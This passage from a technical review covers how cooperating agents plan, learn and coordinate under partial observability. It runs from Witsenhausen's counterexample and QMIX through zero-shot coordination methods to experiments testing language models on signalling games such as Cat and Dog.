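which means that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different predictions about what the team will observe. In the tiger game γ is 0.7 while both agents listen. It drops to 0 when someone opens a door, so the full game fails the condition.

Under these conditions, Liu and Zhang can find an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Finding a nearly optimal joint policy requires further assumptions about the problem's structure. Liu and Zhang also prove that even finding an approximate equilibrium remains PSPACE-hard with information sharing alone or informative observations alone.

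### Actions as messages

Agents that can't send messages can still communicate if one can see the effects of another's actions. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots that agree to meet in one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, and in another place otherwise. Robot 2 can then choose the meeting place by going to A or staying away.

Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample shows how much communication can matter. Two controllers act in turn on a number x, which is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The first sees x exactly and may shift it. The second sees the shifted number plus noise with standard deviation 1, and may subtract any amount from the shifted number. The team tries to minimize the square of what is left plus 0.01 times the square of the first controller's shift.

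In problems like this, the best rule for a single controller with perfect memory is linear, which means it multiplies the readings by constants. With two controllers, the best pair of linear rules has an expected cost of 0.99. One nearly optimal choice is for the first controller to do nothing and the second to subtract its best estimate.

The first controller can instead move x to 10 if it is positive and to −10 if it is negative. The second controller then gets a reading close to 10 or −10, so it almost always knows which value x has and can remove it entirely. The first controller has used the system itself to send a one-bit message. The shifts cost 0.40 on average, and the total cost is also 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rules.

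With this kind of signalling, a planner can't choose the agents' actions first and their messages afterwards. Signalling also makes the planner's problem computationally harder. Liu and colleagues study teams that choose what to share when sharing carries a penalty. They focus on quasi-classical problems, in which an agent affected by another's action also knows what the other agent knew when it acted. Witsenhausen's problem isn't quasi-classical, because the second controller never sees the original x. Liu and colleagues prove that problems outside this class can be PSPACE-hard even with informative observations.

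Even quasi-classical problems are NP-hard if agents can use private information to decide what to send. Liu and colleagues therefore let agents base that decision only on common information, though the messages can contain private observations. Under this restriction and some technical conditions, they show that planning can be done in quasi-polynomial time for several patterns of information sharing.

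The restriction can greatly reduce the value the agents achieve. In the tiger game, it rules out both ways of saving messages, since agent 2 couldn't reply only when it disagrees and agent 1 couldn't stay silent only when it heard the tiger on the right. When each message costs 5, the best remaining option in the table is a single report, worth 2.5 instead of 7.0.

### Links that come and go

In the models so far, agents either can always send a message if they accept a penalty, or share information on a fixed schedule. Al-Husseini and colleagues let the chance of communicating depend on the state and on what the agents do. For instance, a ship and an aircraft might have a link only near a hospital, so part of planning is deciding whether to go there. When agents have a link, they share their complete histories instantly and without errors. The planner knows all the probabilities in advance.

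This semi-decentralised model includes the ordinary Dec-POMDP, full sharing, delayed sharing and messages that carry a penalty as special cases, and solving it is NEXP-complete. Al-Husseini and colleagues extended the search algorithm of Koops and colleagues to solve it exactly, but tested the extension only with two agents and short horizons.

| Problem and horizon | When the agents have a link | Never share | Share when linked | Always share |
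|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 8 | 75% of the time if both listen | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
| Firefighting, 5 | at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing, 5 | both in a marked area | 107.7 | 109.1 | 109.1 |
| Mars rovers, 6 | at or near the same unfinished survey site | 18.6 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| Mars rovers, 6 | at or near the same unfinished drill site | 18.6 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | one at a pick-up or drop-off point, the other next to it | 3.3 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

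The two rover results differ only in where the communication link is. A link at the drill sites, where the rovers have to work together, provides almost all the benefit of constant contact. In the firefighting problem, even constant contact hardly helps.

The 27.2 for the tiger game looks too low. Both agents could keep listening until they have a link and their pooled sounds favour one side, then open the other door together and start again. This simple plan earns at least 38 over eight steps if the link works independently 75% of the time after both listen. The planner may fall short because its local policies take only an agent's own observations as input, so an agent that loses the link can't use what it learned earlier. The description of the game also wrongly gives a hearing accuracy of 75%, since the values for agents who never share match the ones Koops and colleagues found for the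 usual 85%.

### Acting on different information

When communication links are poor, agents can also plan as they go, each from its own belief. If their beliefs differ, they may choose different joint actions, each expecting the others to do something they won't. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) looks for ways to prevent this with few messages.

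Agents can agree on a plan and still choose a poor one. In one example, two agents searching for fires have each checked their own cell without telling the other. Each is unsure about its partner's cell, so both conclude that they should swap places. The swap wastes a move, because together they already know about both cells. If they had pooled their information, they would have gone to a third cell that neither had checked.

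Their algorithm has each agent do the following:

1. List everything the partner might have observed without sharing, and find the best joint action for each case as if the two had pooled their information.
2. Choose the joint action that is most likely to be the best. If its probability is below a threshold, communicate instead.
3. Repeat this reasoning from the partner's side to estimate the chance that the partner will choose the same joint action.
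4. Share more data if doing so would change the expected result of the chosen action by enough.

The method handles two agents with error-free, instant messages. The agents plan sequences of actions that don't react to later observations, but they can replan after carrying out part of a sequence. Listing both agents' possible observations quickly becomes computationally demanding, and the tests were small.

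On a 4 × 4 grid with four rounds of planning, agents that never communicated chose different joint actions 50% of the time. The new algorithm cut this to 25% while communicating about an eighth as often as agents that always share. An earlier algorithm that aims only for agreement matched it on both measures. The new algorithm scored −7.45 when judged by the team's pooled information, compared with −7.55 for the earlier one, −7.57 without communication and −7.44 with constant sharing. The reported spreads are around 0.4 to 0.5, so these score differences are weak evidence that the new algorithm improves results.

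The remaining disagreement was to be expected, since the threshold in this test let an agent act on a choice with only a 20% chance of being the best. A stricter setting for step 4 raised communication to 62.5% of the maximum, but the agents still chose different actions 25% of the time.

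## How well do agents coordinate when they learn instead?

A planner needs a model that gives the probability of every state change and observation. When nobody can specify one, or the problem is too large to plan for, agents can instead learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Learning methods handle far more states and agents than exact planners, but they are rarely guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

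### Learning as if alone

In independent Q-learning, each agent learns as if it were the only one. Agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) of the total reward that follows if it takes action aᵢ after local history hᵢ. After each step, the learning algorithm sees the team's reward r and the agent's new history hᵢ′, and updates the estimate:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ].

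Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one.

Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that each agent is in effect looking for a best response to its partners, as in JESP. But JESP holds the partners' policies fixed, while here the partners are learning too, so the problem keeps changing.

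The Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows the effect. Two agents each pick one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and share the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | **11** | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: action 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. Agent 1's three actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, and agent 2's earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so both come to prefer action 3. Agent 2 then finds that action 2 earns 6 instead of 5. After agent 2 switches, agent 1 finds that action 2 earns 7 instead of 6. Both then stay with action 2, because an agent that tries action 1 alone gets −30. For agent 1, the value of action 2 has risen from −7.7 to 7, although the rules of the game have not changed.

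The reward of 11 is called a shadowed equilibrium because the penalties for missing it make a worse outcome look safer. One remedy is for agents to be optimistic about their partners. Distributed Q-learning never lowers an estimate, so an agent that has once earned 11 with action 1 keeps trying it. This works if the agents can see the state and nothing is random. It would fail badly in the tiger game, because each agent would value opening a door at 20, the best result it ever had, even though acting on a single sound loses 12.2 on average. Hysteretic Q-learning compromises by lowering estimates more slowly than it raises them.

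Some methods skip the value table and adjust each agent's policy directly, in whichever direction raises the reward. If all the agents update simultaneously from the same episodes, their separate adjustments add up to an adjustment of the joint policy, and they reach a local optimum under mild conditions. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Amato still knew of no multi-agent learning algorithm guaranteed to find the global optimum under partial observability.

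### Training together, acting apart

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents train in a simulator, where the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts using only its own history. This is the learning equivalent of computing a plan centrally and having each agent carry out its part independently.

The algorithm could learn a single value for every joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the team, and agents with separate views could not look up the best one. Value decomposition networks (VDN) instead build the team's value from one local value per agent:

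Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

If every agent picks its highest-value action, the sum of their values is also as high as possible. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) reported much better results with this method than with independent learners or one fully central learner.

A sum is more restrictive than necessary. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, accepts any combination

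Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

In words, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. A neural network with non-negative weights combines the agents' values into Q_tot. The weights can depend on the true state because they are needed only during training. Training reduces the squared difference between Q_tot and the target r + γ · max Q_tot, where the max is taken at the next step. VDN and QMIX both correspond to a coordination graph with no links. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies the same approach to teams of language models.

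The price of this convenience is that an agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its partner does. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, tested QMIX on this game:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | **12** | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 should prefer A if agent 2 plays A, and B or C otherwise. No monotone combination of the agents' individual values can express that preference. QMIX gave agent 1 a value of −5.3 for A and 0.1 for both B and C, and agent 2's values were almost the same. It estimated that playing A together would earn −12, when it actually earns 12, so the agents chose B or C and earned 0.

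QMIX can fail here even though a monotone function could lead the agents to the right choice. If they tried all nine pairs of actions equally often, the closest monotone fit would assign 12 to both playing A and −6 to every other pair. But learners mostly repeat what already looks good. If each agent tries A only 5% of the time, they both play it in fewer than 3% of the rounds in which either does. The rest of those rounds earn −12, which pulls down the estimate for A. Such games are not rare. *QTRAN* (2019) tested 310 random games with three actions per agent, and VDN and QMIX missed the best joint action in more than half of the non-monotonic ones.

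Hu and colleagues removed the monotonicity constraint and found that the agents learned to play A together. Without the constraint, the agents' local choices might not match the best joint action. Hu and colleagues prove, though only for one-step games, that such mismatches are unstable if the agents mostly act on their current estimates, because a small change in the estimates is then enough to push learning away from the mistake. Their method also beat QMIX on hard StarCraft and football tasks, but the version used there included a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states and a different training target, so removing the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

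### Does a central critic help?

Actor-critic methods train two things: an actor, which is the agent's policy, and a critic, which estimates how good the results will be. With a central critic, the estimate can use everyone's information, and the agents discard the critic after training. The actor for agent i moves in the direction

∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) · Aᵢ,

which makes an action more likely if its advantage Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

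A shared reward doesn't reveal which agent deserves the credit for it. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which compares the action an agent took with what it would have done on average, holding the other agents' actions fixed:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ over a′ of πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′)),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. Suppose both agents in the Climb Game choose at random and happen to play action 1 together. The reward is 11, agent 1's average against that partner action is −6.3, and its advantage is 17.3.

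This is useful feedback about one round, but it does not remove the shadow. Action 1 has an advantage of −24.3 when the partner plays action 2 and −1.7 when the partner plays action 3. Its average over all three partner actions is −2.9, so agent 1 still learns to avoid it. A local critic would give the same average. Amato reports that central and local critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions, and that in practice central critics often do about as well and sometimes worse.

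A critic that is given only the true state can also mislead the actors. In the tiger game, listening doesn't move the tiger, so such a critic scores it as a loss of 2 with no benefit. The agents do gain knowledge by listening, but that knowledge is part of their histories, not the state. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that COMA's original convergence argument holds only if the agents can see everything.

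### High scores on easy tests

For several years, the main test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle. In 2020, Rashid and colleagues reported that QMIX clearly outperformed independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA on it. These rankings are now mostly of historical interest. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports that existing methods are close to optimal on the challenge, and takes this as a sign that the challenge contains too little chance and hidden information. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) cites an earlier finding that policies could solve many of the original maps using only the time step, without observing the battle.

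Newer versions of SMAC are harder to solve by memorization. SMACv2 generates new scenarios for each test, and SMAC-HARD varies the opponent's strategy (*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, checked whether popular tests require agents to reason from their histories. They trained agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios, using one method with local critics and one with a central critic. Memory reliably improved the score in only 16 scenarios (43%). It did so in all 12 StarCraft-style maps but in none of the 16 scenarios based on the cooking game Overcooked. In five of the Overcooked scenarios, agents can observe everything.

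Memory may also bring no benefit because the agents failed to use it. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to remember hints, yet memory made no significant difference. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the learning methods. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much better the agents could have done, since a high score may come from an easy test and a low one from poor learning.

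### Maintaining four components

To measure how well learning agents coordinate, we need to know the best achievable result. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses a maintenance problem designed to be small enough for a central planner to solve almost optimally. Four agents each look after one component, which can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step, an agent can do nothing, inspect or repair. An undamaged component has an 18% to 28% chance of becoming badly damaged per step, and a badly damaged one has a 13% to 22% chance of failing.

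A repair costs 30 to 90, depending on the component, and an inspection costs 3 to 8. Taking action also adds a mobilization cost of 4, which gives agents a reason to coordinate their timing. The team incurs a penalty of 750 times the probability that the whole system is down. Each step's costs count 20% less than the previous step's.

The experiments vary how many components the system needs. If it needs all four, it has no redundancy, and if it needs only one, the other three are spares. For each version, a single-agent planner called SARSOP computed a plan using information about all four components. The "price of decentralization" is the extra cost of the learned policy relative to this plan:

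Δ = (C_dec − C*) / C* × 100%.

In the table, the average covers seven methods, using the best of ten training runs for each. The best learners include only those whose agents see just their own component.

| Components needed | Cost of central plan | Cost with best local learner | Loss of best local learner | Average loss | Cost of best heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 747.5 | 746.6 | about 0 | 0.3% | 913.0 |
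| 3 | 303.9 | 309.2 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 358.5 |
| 2 | 138.6 | 144.3 | 4.1% | 5.6% | 159.3 |
| 1 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 6.3% | 10.3% | 70.2 |

Part of the rise comes from dividing by a smaller number, since a system with more spares is cheaper to run. In absolute terms, the average extra cost is 2.0 with no redundancy, then 6.6, 7.8 and 5.2 as redundancy increases. Redundancy therefore raises the extra cost, but the extra cost does not keep growing with every spare.

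These figures are also for the best runs. When one component is enough, the 6.3% came from a central-critic method whose typical run lost about 10%. Another method, with local critics, had costs of 222 in two of its ten runs, more than four times the central plan's.

### Why do spare parts make coordination harder?

Bhustali and colleagues use a one-step game to explain part of the problem. Two components have failed, and each agent decides whether to repair its own. Suppose repairs cost 5 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, and a system failure costs 100.

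| Who repairs | Reward if both components must work | Reward if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | −100 | −100 |
| only agent 1 | −105 | −5 |
| only agent 2 | −103 | **−3** |
| both | **−8** | −8 |

If both components must work, agent 1 should repair its own as long as the chance that agent 2 does the same is above 5%. Each agent's repairs make the other's more worthwhile, so as one learns to repair more often, the other does too. If one component is enough, agent 1 should repair unless it is at least 95% sure that agent 2 will. Because one agent's repair makes the other's less worthwhile, they have to settle on which of them will repair, and the other has to trust that agent to do it.

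VDN cannot distinguish these two situations. Averaged over the other agent's possible actions, repairing is better than doing nothing by 45 for agent 1 and by 47 for agent 2 in both columns. Both agents therefore repair in either situation, which wastes 5 if one component is enough. QMIX has the same problem. To represent one repair as better than none, it must rank repairing above doing nothing for each agent, so both agents repair.

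In the full problem, the central plan inspects and maintains components 1 and 2 and lets components 3 and 4, the two most expensive, fail. Most of the learned policies also abandon components 3 and 4, but coordinate less well on the other two. In the best of them, agents 1 and 2 take turns in an unusual way. Agent 1 repairs every five steps starting at step 7, and agent 2 every five steps starting at step 4. Neither agent sees a clock or inspects anything, but each one's belief about its own component worsens at a predictable rate after a repair, so the belief works as a timer.

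### Missing information or poor learning?

The central plan uses information about all four components, so some of the loss might be unavoidable for agents with local views. During execution, each agent in six of the seven methods sees only a belief about its own component. The seventh method, DCMAC, gives every agent all four beliefs but chooses each agent's action separately.

When one component is enough, DCMAC still loses 6.8%. Its best run maintained only component 2. Missing information cannot explain the loss, because agents with all four beliefs could each carry out their own part of the central plan. Two fully central learners, which have the same information but choose the joint action as a whole, lose only about 1%. But when three components are needed, they do no better than the local learners, so ordinary learning errors may account for most of the gap in that case.

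The six methods with local views lose 10.9% on average when one component is enough. Since one of them found a policy that loses 6.3%, missing information can account for at most 6.3 percentage points, and at least 4.6 must come from poor learning. Nobody has computed the best joint policy for agents with these views, so it is unknown how much of the remaining 6.3 points comes from missing information and how much from poor learning.

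The agents also had less information than a Dec-POMDP would allow. Bhustali and colleagues left out the time step because a single controller with an infinite horizon doesn't need it. But a shared clock can help a team because it lets agents take turns without communicating, as in the repeated three-step tiger plan.

The comparison may also understate the losses, because SARSOP ran out of time after 48 hours without proving its plans optimal. When one component is enough, SARSOP's bounds allow a central plan costing as little as 43.7, rather than the 50.4 used as the reference.

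### What a comparison with heuristics would have missed

The heuristic in the table inspects the riskiest components at regular intervals and repairs any that look too damaged. It is a reasonable baseline because Bhustali and colleagues searched for its best settings. When one working component is enough, the best local learner costs 24% less than this heuristic and the worst of the seven methods costs 17% less, so all seven would have looked successful without the central plan for comparison.

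The agents lose the most relative to the central plan when one component is enough, which is the case with the most redundancy. Comparing them only with the heuristic would also have suggested that they do best there, because the heuristic is further from optimal in that case. On average, the learned policies cost 21% less than the heuristic when one component is enough, and 18% less when all four are needed.

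The same trend appeared in systems with two and three components, and with a lower penalty for failure. SARSOP could provide a reference only for systems with up to four components. Earlier maintenance studies trained teams for systems with up to 100 components but compared them only with heuristics, so their results don't show how much those teams lost by acting separately.

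## Can agents coordinate with partners built separately?

Agents that train together can develop habits that other agents don't share. In the maintenance problem, for example, two agents learned to take turns repairing on a fixed timetable. An agent from another training run might follow a different timetable that works just as well with its own partner. An arbitrary rule that works only if all the agents use the same one is called a convention.

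*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which developers can agree on a general learning method but not on their agents' policies.

Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If both pull the same lever, they each earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Agents from separate runs will probably have settled on different levers, and earn 0.11 on average. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but ordinary training steers agents away from it because it pays less.

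Testing agents with the partners they trained with is called self-play, and testing them with separately trained partners is called cross-play. Hu and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents to play Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

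### Other-play

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, trains agents not to rely on arbitrary labels. It needs a list of the problem's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations without changing any probability or reward. In Hanabi, for example, swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game the same. Training works as follows:

1. Before each practice game, draw a random relabelling for each agent separately.
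2. Let each agent observe and act through its own relabelling, so that one agent's red may be the other's blue.
3. Update the policies to increase the team's reward, as in ordinary training.

This maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ, where J is the team's expected reward. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the effect with this game:

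| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | **2** | −2 | 1 |
| Agent 1: B | −2 | **2** | 1 |
| Agent 1: C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, the agents learn to play A together or B together and earn 2. In other-play, the relabelling turns A into B half the time, so a plan to play A together earns 0 on average. C stays the same under every relabelling and earns 1, so the agents learn to play it.

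In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. The score reached 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, though without other-play, the extra task still raised it to 17.65. Twenty people from a board game club each played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

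Other-play removes only conventions that break a symmetry it has been given. One of the Hanabi agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play can't remove this convention because swapping the colours doesn't change it.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that other-play can also have several incompatible best solutions. Suppose two agents choose twice between two identical levers and happen to match the first time. They could then both stay or both switch, and neither rule depends on the labels. Developers could agree on how to break such ties, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary agreements.

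### Cat and Dog

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) introduced the Cat and Dog game in *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and can guess which it is or quit.

| What Alice does | What Bob sees | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| quits | the game ends | 1 |
| removes the wall | the animal | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| turns a light on or leaves it off | only the light | 10 if Bob guesses right, −10 if he guesses wrong, 0.5 if he quits |

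Suppose Alice signals with the light, Bob guesses, and p is the probability that they use the same convention. The expected reward is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, so without further information p is 0.5 and the signal is worth nothing on average. When Hu and colleagues trained agents separately through self-play, about half of the cross-play pairs scored 10 and the rest −10.

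Off-belief learning avoids this by controlling how agents interpret each other's past actions:

1. Choose a reference policy, usually one that acts at random.
2. Work out what each agent would believe if all past actions had come from the reference policy. A random Alice would be equally likely to turn on the light for either animal, so Bob learns nothing from it.
3. Find the best action for that belief, assuming that everyone follows the new policy from then on. If Bob sees only the light, guessing is worth 0, so he quits for 0.5. If he sees the animal, he names it.
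4. Choose earlier actions in the same way. Alice can expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from quitting and 5 from removing the wall, so she removes the wall.

Hu and colleagues prove that in turn-based games this procedure has only one solution for a given reference policy, so separate runs should agree. Developers can then repeat the procedure with the new policy as the reference, which lets agents infer more from each other's actions. In Hanabi, for example, an agent from the second round (level 2) assumes that its partner tends to give hints about useful cards.

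| Hanabi agents | Self-play | Cross-play | With an agent trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The higher levels reintroduce conventions, but ones that separate runs can reproduce. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) reports that a measure of convention use in Hanabi rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

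Off-belief learning also has limits. If agents move simultaneously, the designer has to impose an order of moves to get a unique solution, and that order can affect the result. The agents can't learn a partner's convention during a game, because they keep interpreting its actions as if they came from the reference policy.

Forkel and colleagues found that a standard learning method can work without a list of symmetries or a reference policy. They gave agents a bonus for keeping their choices random, and proved that in an idealized form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same joint policy. In the three-action game above, A and B each earn about 0.33 against a random partner and C earns 1, so every run comes to favor C. After training, each agent takes its most likely action. The method produced the best Hanabi cross-play scores at the time, but in some games the bonus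 needed is so large that the resulting policy is poor.

### Language models and "natural" conventions

Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models can solve such problems from a written description, without training on the game. Their nine small environments include Cat and Dog, as well as a tunnel too narrow for two agents to pass and a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The researchers explained cross-play in the prompts and asked the agents to do well at it.

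Text agents read the game so far and choose an action each turn. Code agents write a program with a policy for each player, so half of one program can be paired with half of another. The table gives the average scores of code agents in Cat and Dog.

| Model | One program playing both roles | Two programs from the same model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
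| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

Always removing the wall would have scored 5 in every column. The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so its individual figures are rough.

Many programs matched "cat" with "on" because they put both first in their lists. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which put "off" first and matched it with "cat". Alphabetical order is no more reliable, since cat comes before dog in English but after it in German.

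Text agents made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, but still used "light on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite convention natural and guessed dog. Some models didn't send a usable signal. Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on for both animals and averaged −0.75 when paired with itself.

If a model had a consistent idea of what was natural, it could safely signal to a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling agents that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

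### Do more capable models coordinate better?

The evidence is mixed. The table shows how often three newer models removed the wall when they were allowed different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped all three, especially Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high. Hayler and colleagues found that when smaller models reasoned for longer, they were more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist.

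Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light. The small model may not have understood the game better, since it quit more often when the description was in German, even though the rewards were the same.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where the aim is to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. People often manage this by choosing an option that stands out, known as a focal point. The models often matched or beat people, but did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning did not help here. One model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option, even though the options were in random order.

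### A shared text, and what it costs

Hayler and colleagues also gave every agent the same short text of coordination principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. In the version they wrote by hand, they told agents to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one and any division of roles that could be reversed.

When four models played Cat and Dog as text agents with this text, all 16 pairings scored exactly 5, compared with an average of 3.3 without it. Showing the agents examples of good coordination in other games gave an average of 4.3, but each pairing played only five games, so this may not be a real improvement. For code agents from different models, the text raised the average from −0.5 to 4.5.

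The results were less consistent in other games. On the bridge, the text raised the average score of paired Grok 4.1 Fast text agents from −150 to −16, mainly by preventing collapses. But the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30% because the agents got stuck waiting for each other to go first.

The text can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, revealing the answer in every round earns a total of 50. The team can earn more if Alice uses the same signalling rule throughout and Bob quits the first round for 0.5, then sees the right answer. That teaches him what her signals mean, whichever rule she uses, and the team earns 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. With the text, Grok 4.1 Fast text agents instead revealed the answer in every round, and their score fell from 95.8 to 50.

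That comparison probably overstates the loss for agents built separately. A pair that has to learn a convention during the game can't expect to score as high as 95.8, so the two copies of Grok probably shared a convention from the start. Among code agents from different models, the text raised the average score from 25 to 36, though the uncertainty is large.

The evidence of a loss is clearer in a small card game with two equally good conventions worth 10 and a safe option worth 8. Without the text, code agents from different models averaged 9.5, because nearly all of them matched the letters A and C with cards 1 and 2 in that order. With the text, they averaged 7.1, less than the safe option. The text discouraged an arbitrary convention that the agents already shared.

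### What small games leave out

Hayler and colleagues consider success in these games necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination. An agent can get the best zero-shot score in Cat and Dog by always playing safe, without reasoning about its partner. If an agent signals instead, the game can't show whether it misjudged its partner's beliefs or failed to notice that they have no shared convention.

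They also tested text agents on a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. Mismatched conventions again caused most of the failures, but the shared texts did not improve the scores. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used a hint to point out a playable card, but the hint also covered a useless duplicate. GPT-5.2 treated both cards as playable and played the duplicate, which ended the game with a score of 0.

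Many deployed agents can talk freely, unlike the agents in these games, but they may still misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve mazes in pairs. Each agent saw about half of the maze, and both had to agree on every move. Most models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves.

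In one pair, an agent gave positions as (row, column) and its partner read them as (column, row). The mistake was not immediately obvious because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. More successful models, such as OpenAI's o3, set out a full coordinate system in their first message. When Davidson and colleagues let a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over, much of the gap between them disappeared.

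## Does the theory fit teams of language-model agents?

The maze-solving agents that confused rows with columns shared a goal, could talk freely and each saw half the maze. A Dec-POMDP can describe such a team, and researchers have begun to use it this way. But the theory also assumes a known model, a shared reward, a fixed set of agents, synchronous steps and a joint plan, and many real teams of language models lack several of these.

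### Writing the team as a Dec-POMDP

The table applies the definition in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* to a team of programming agents.

| Element | In a team of programming agents |
|---|---|
| agents | copies of one model, or different models, each with its own prompt |
| state | the shared files and running programs, plus anything about the user that the system can't see |
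| action | a complete reply, which may contain a message, an edit or a call to a tool |
| observation | the text that comes back, such as a teammate's message, a file or a test result |
| local history | the instructions, observations and earlier replies in the agent's context window |
| reward | one score for the whole team, such as the share of tests the program passes |
| horizon | the number of turns |

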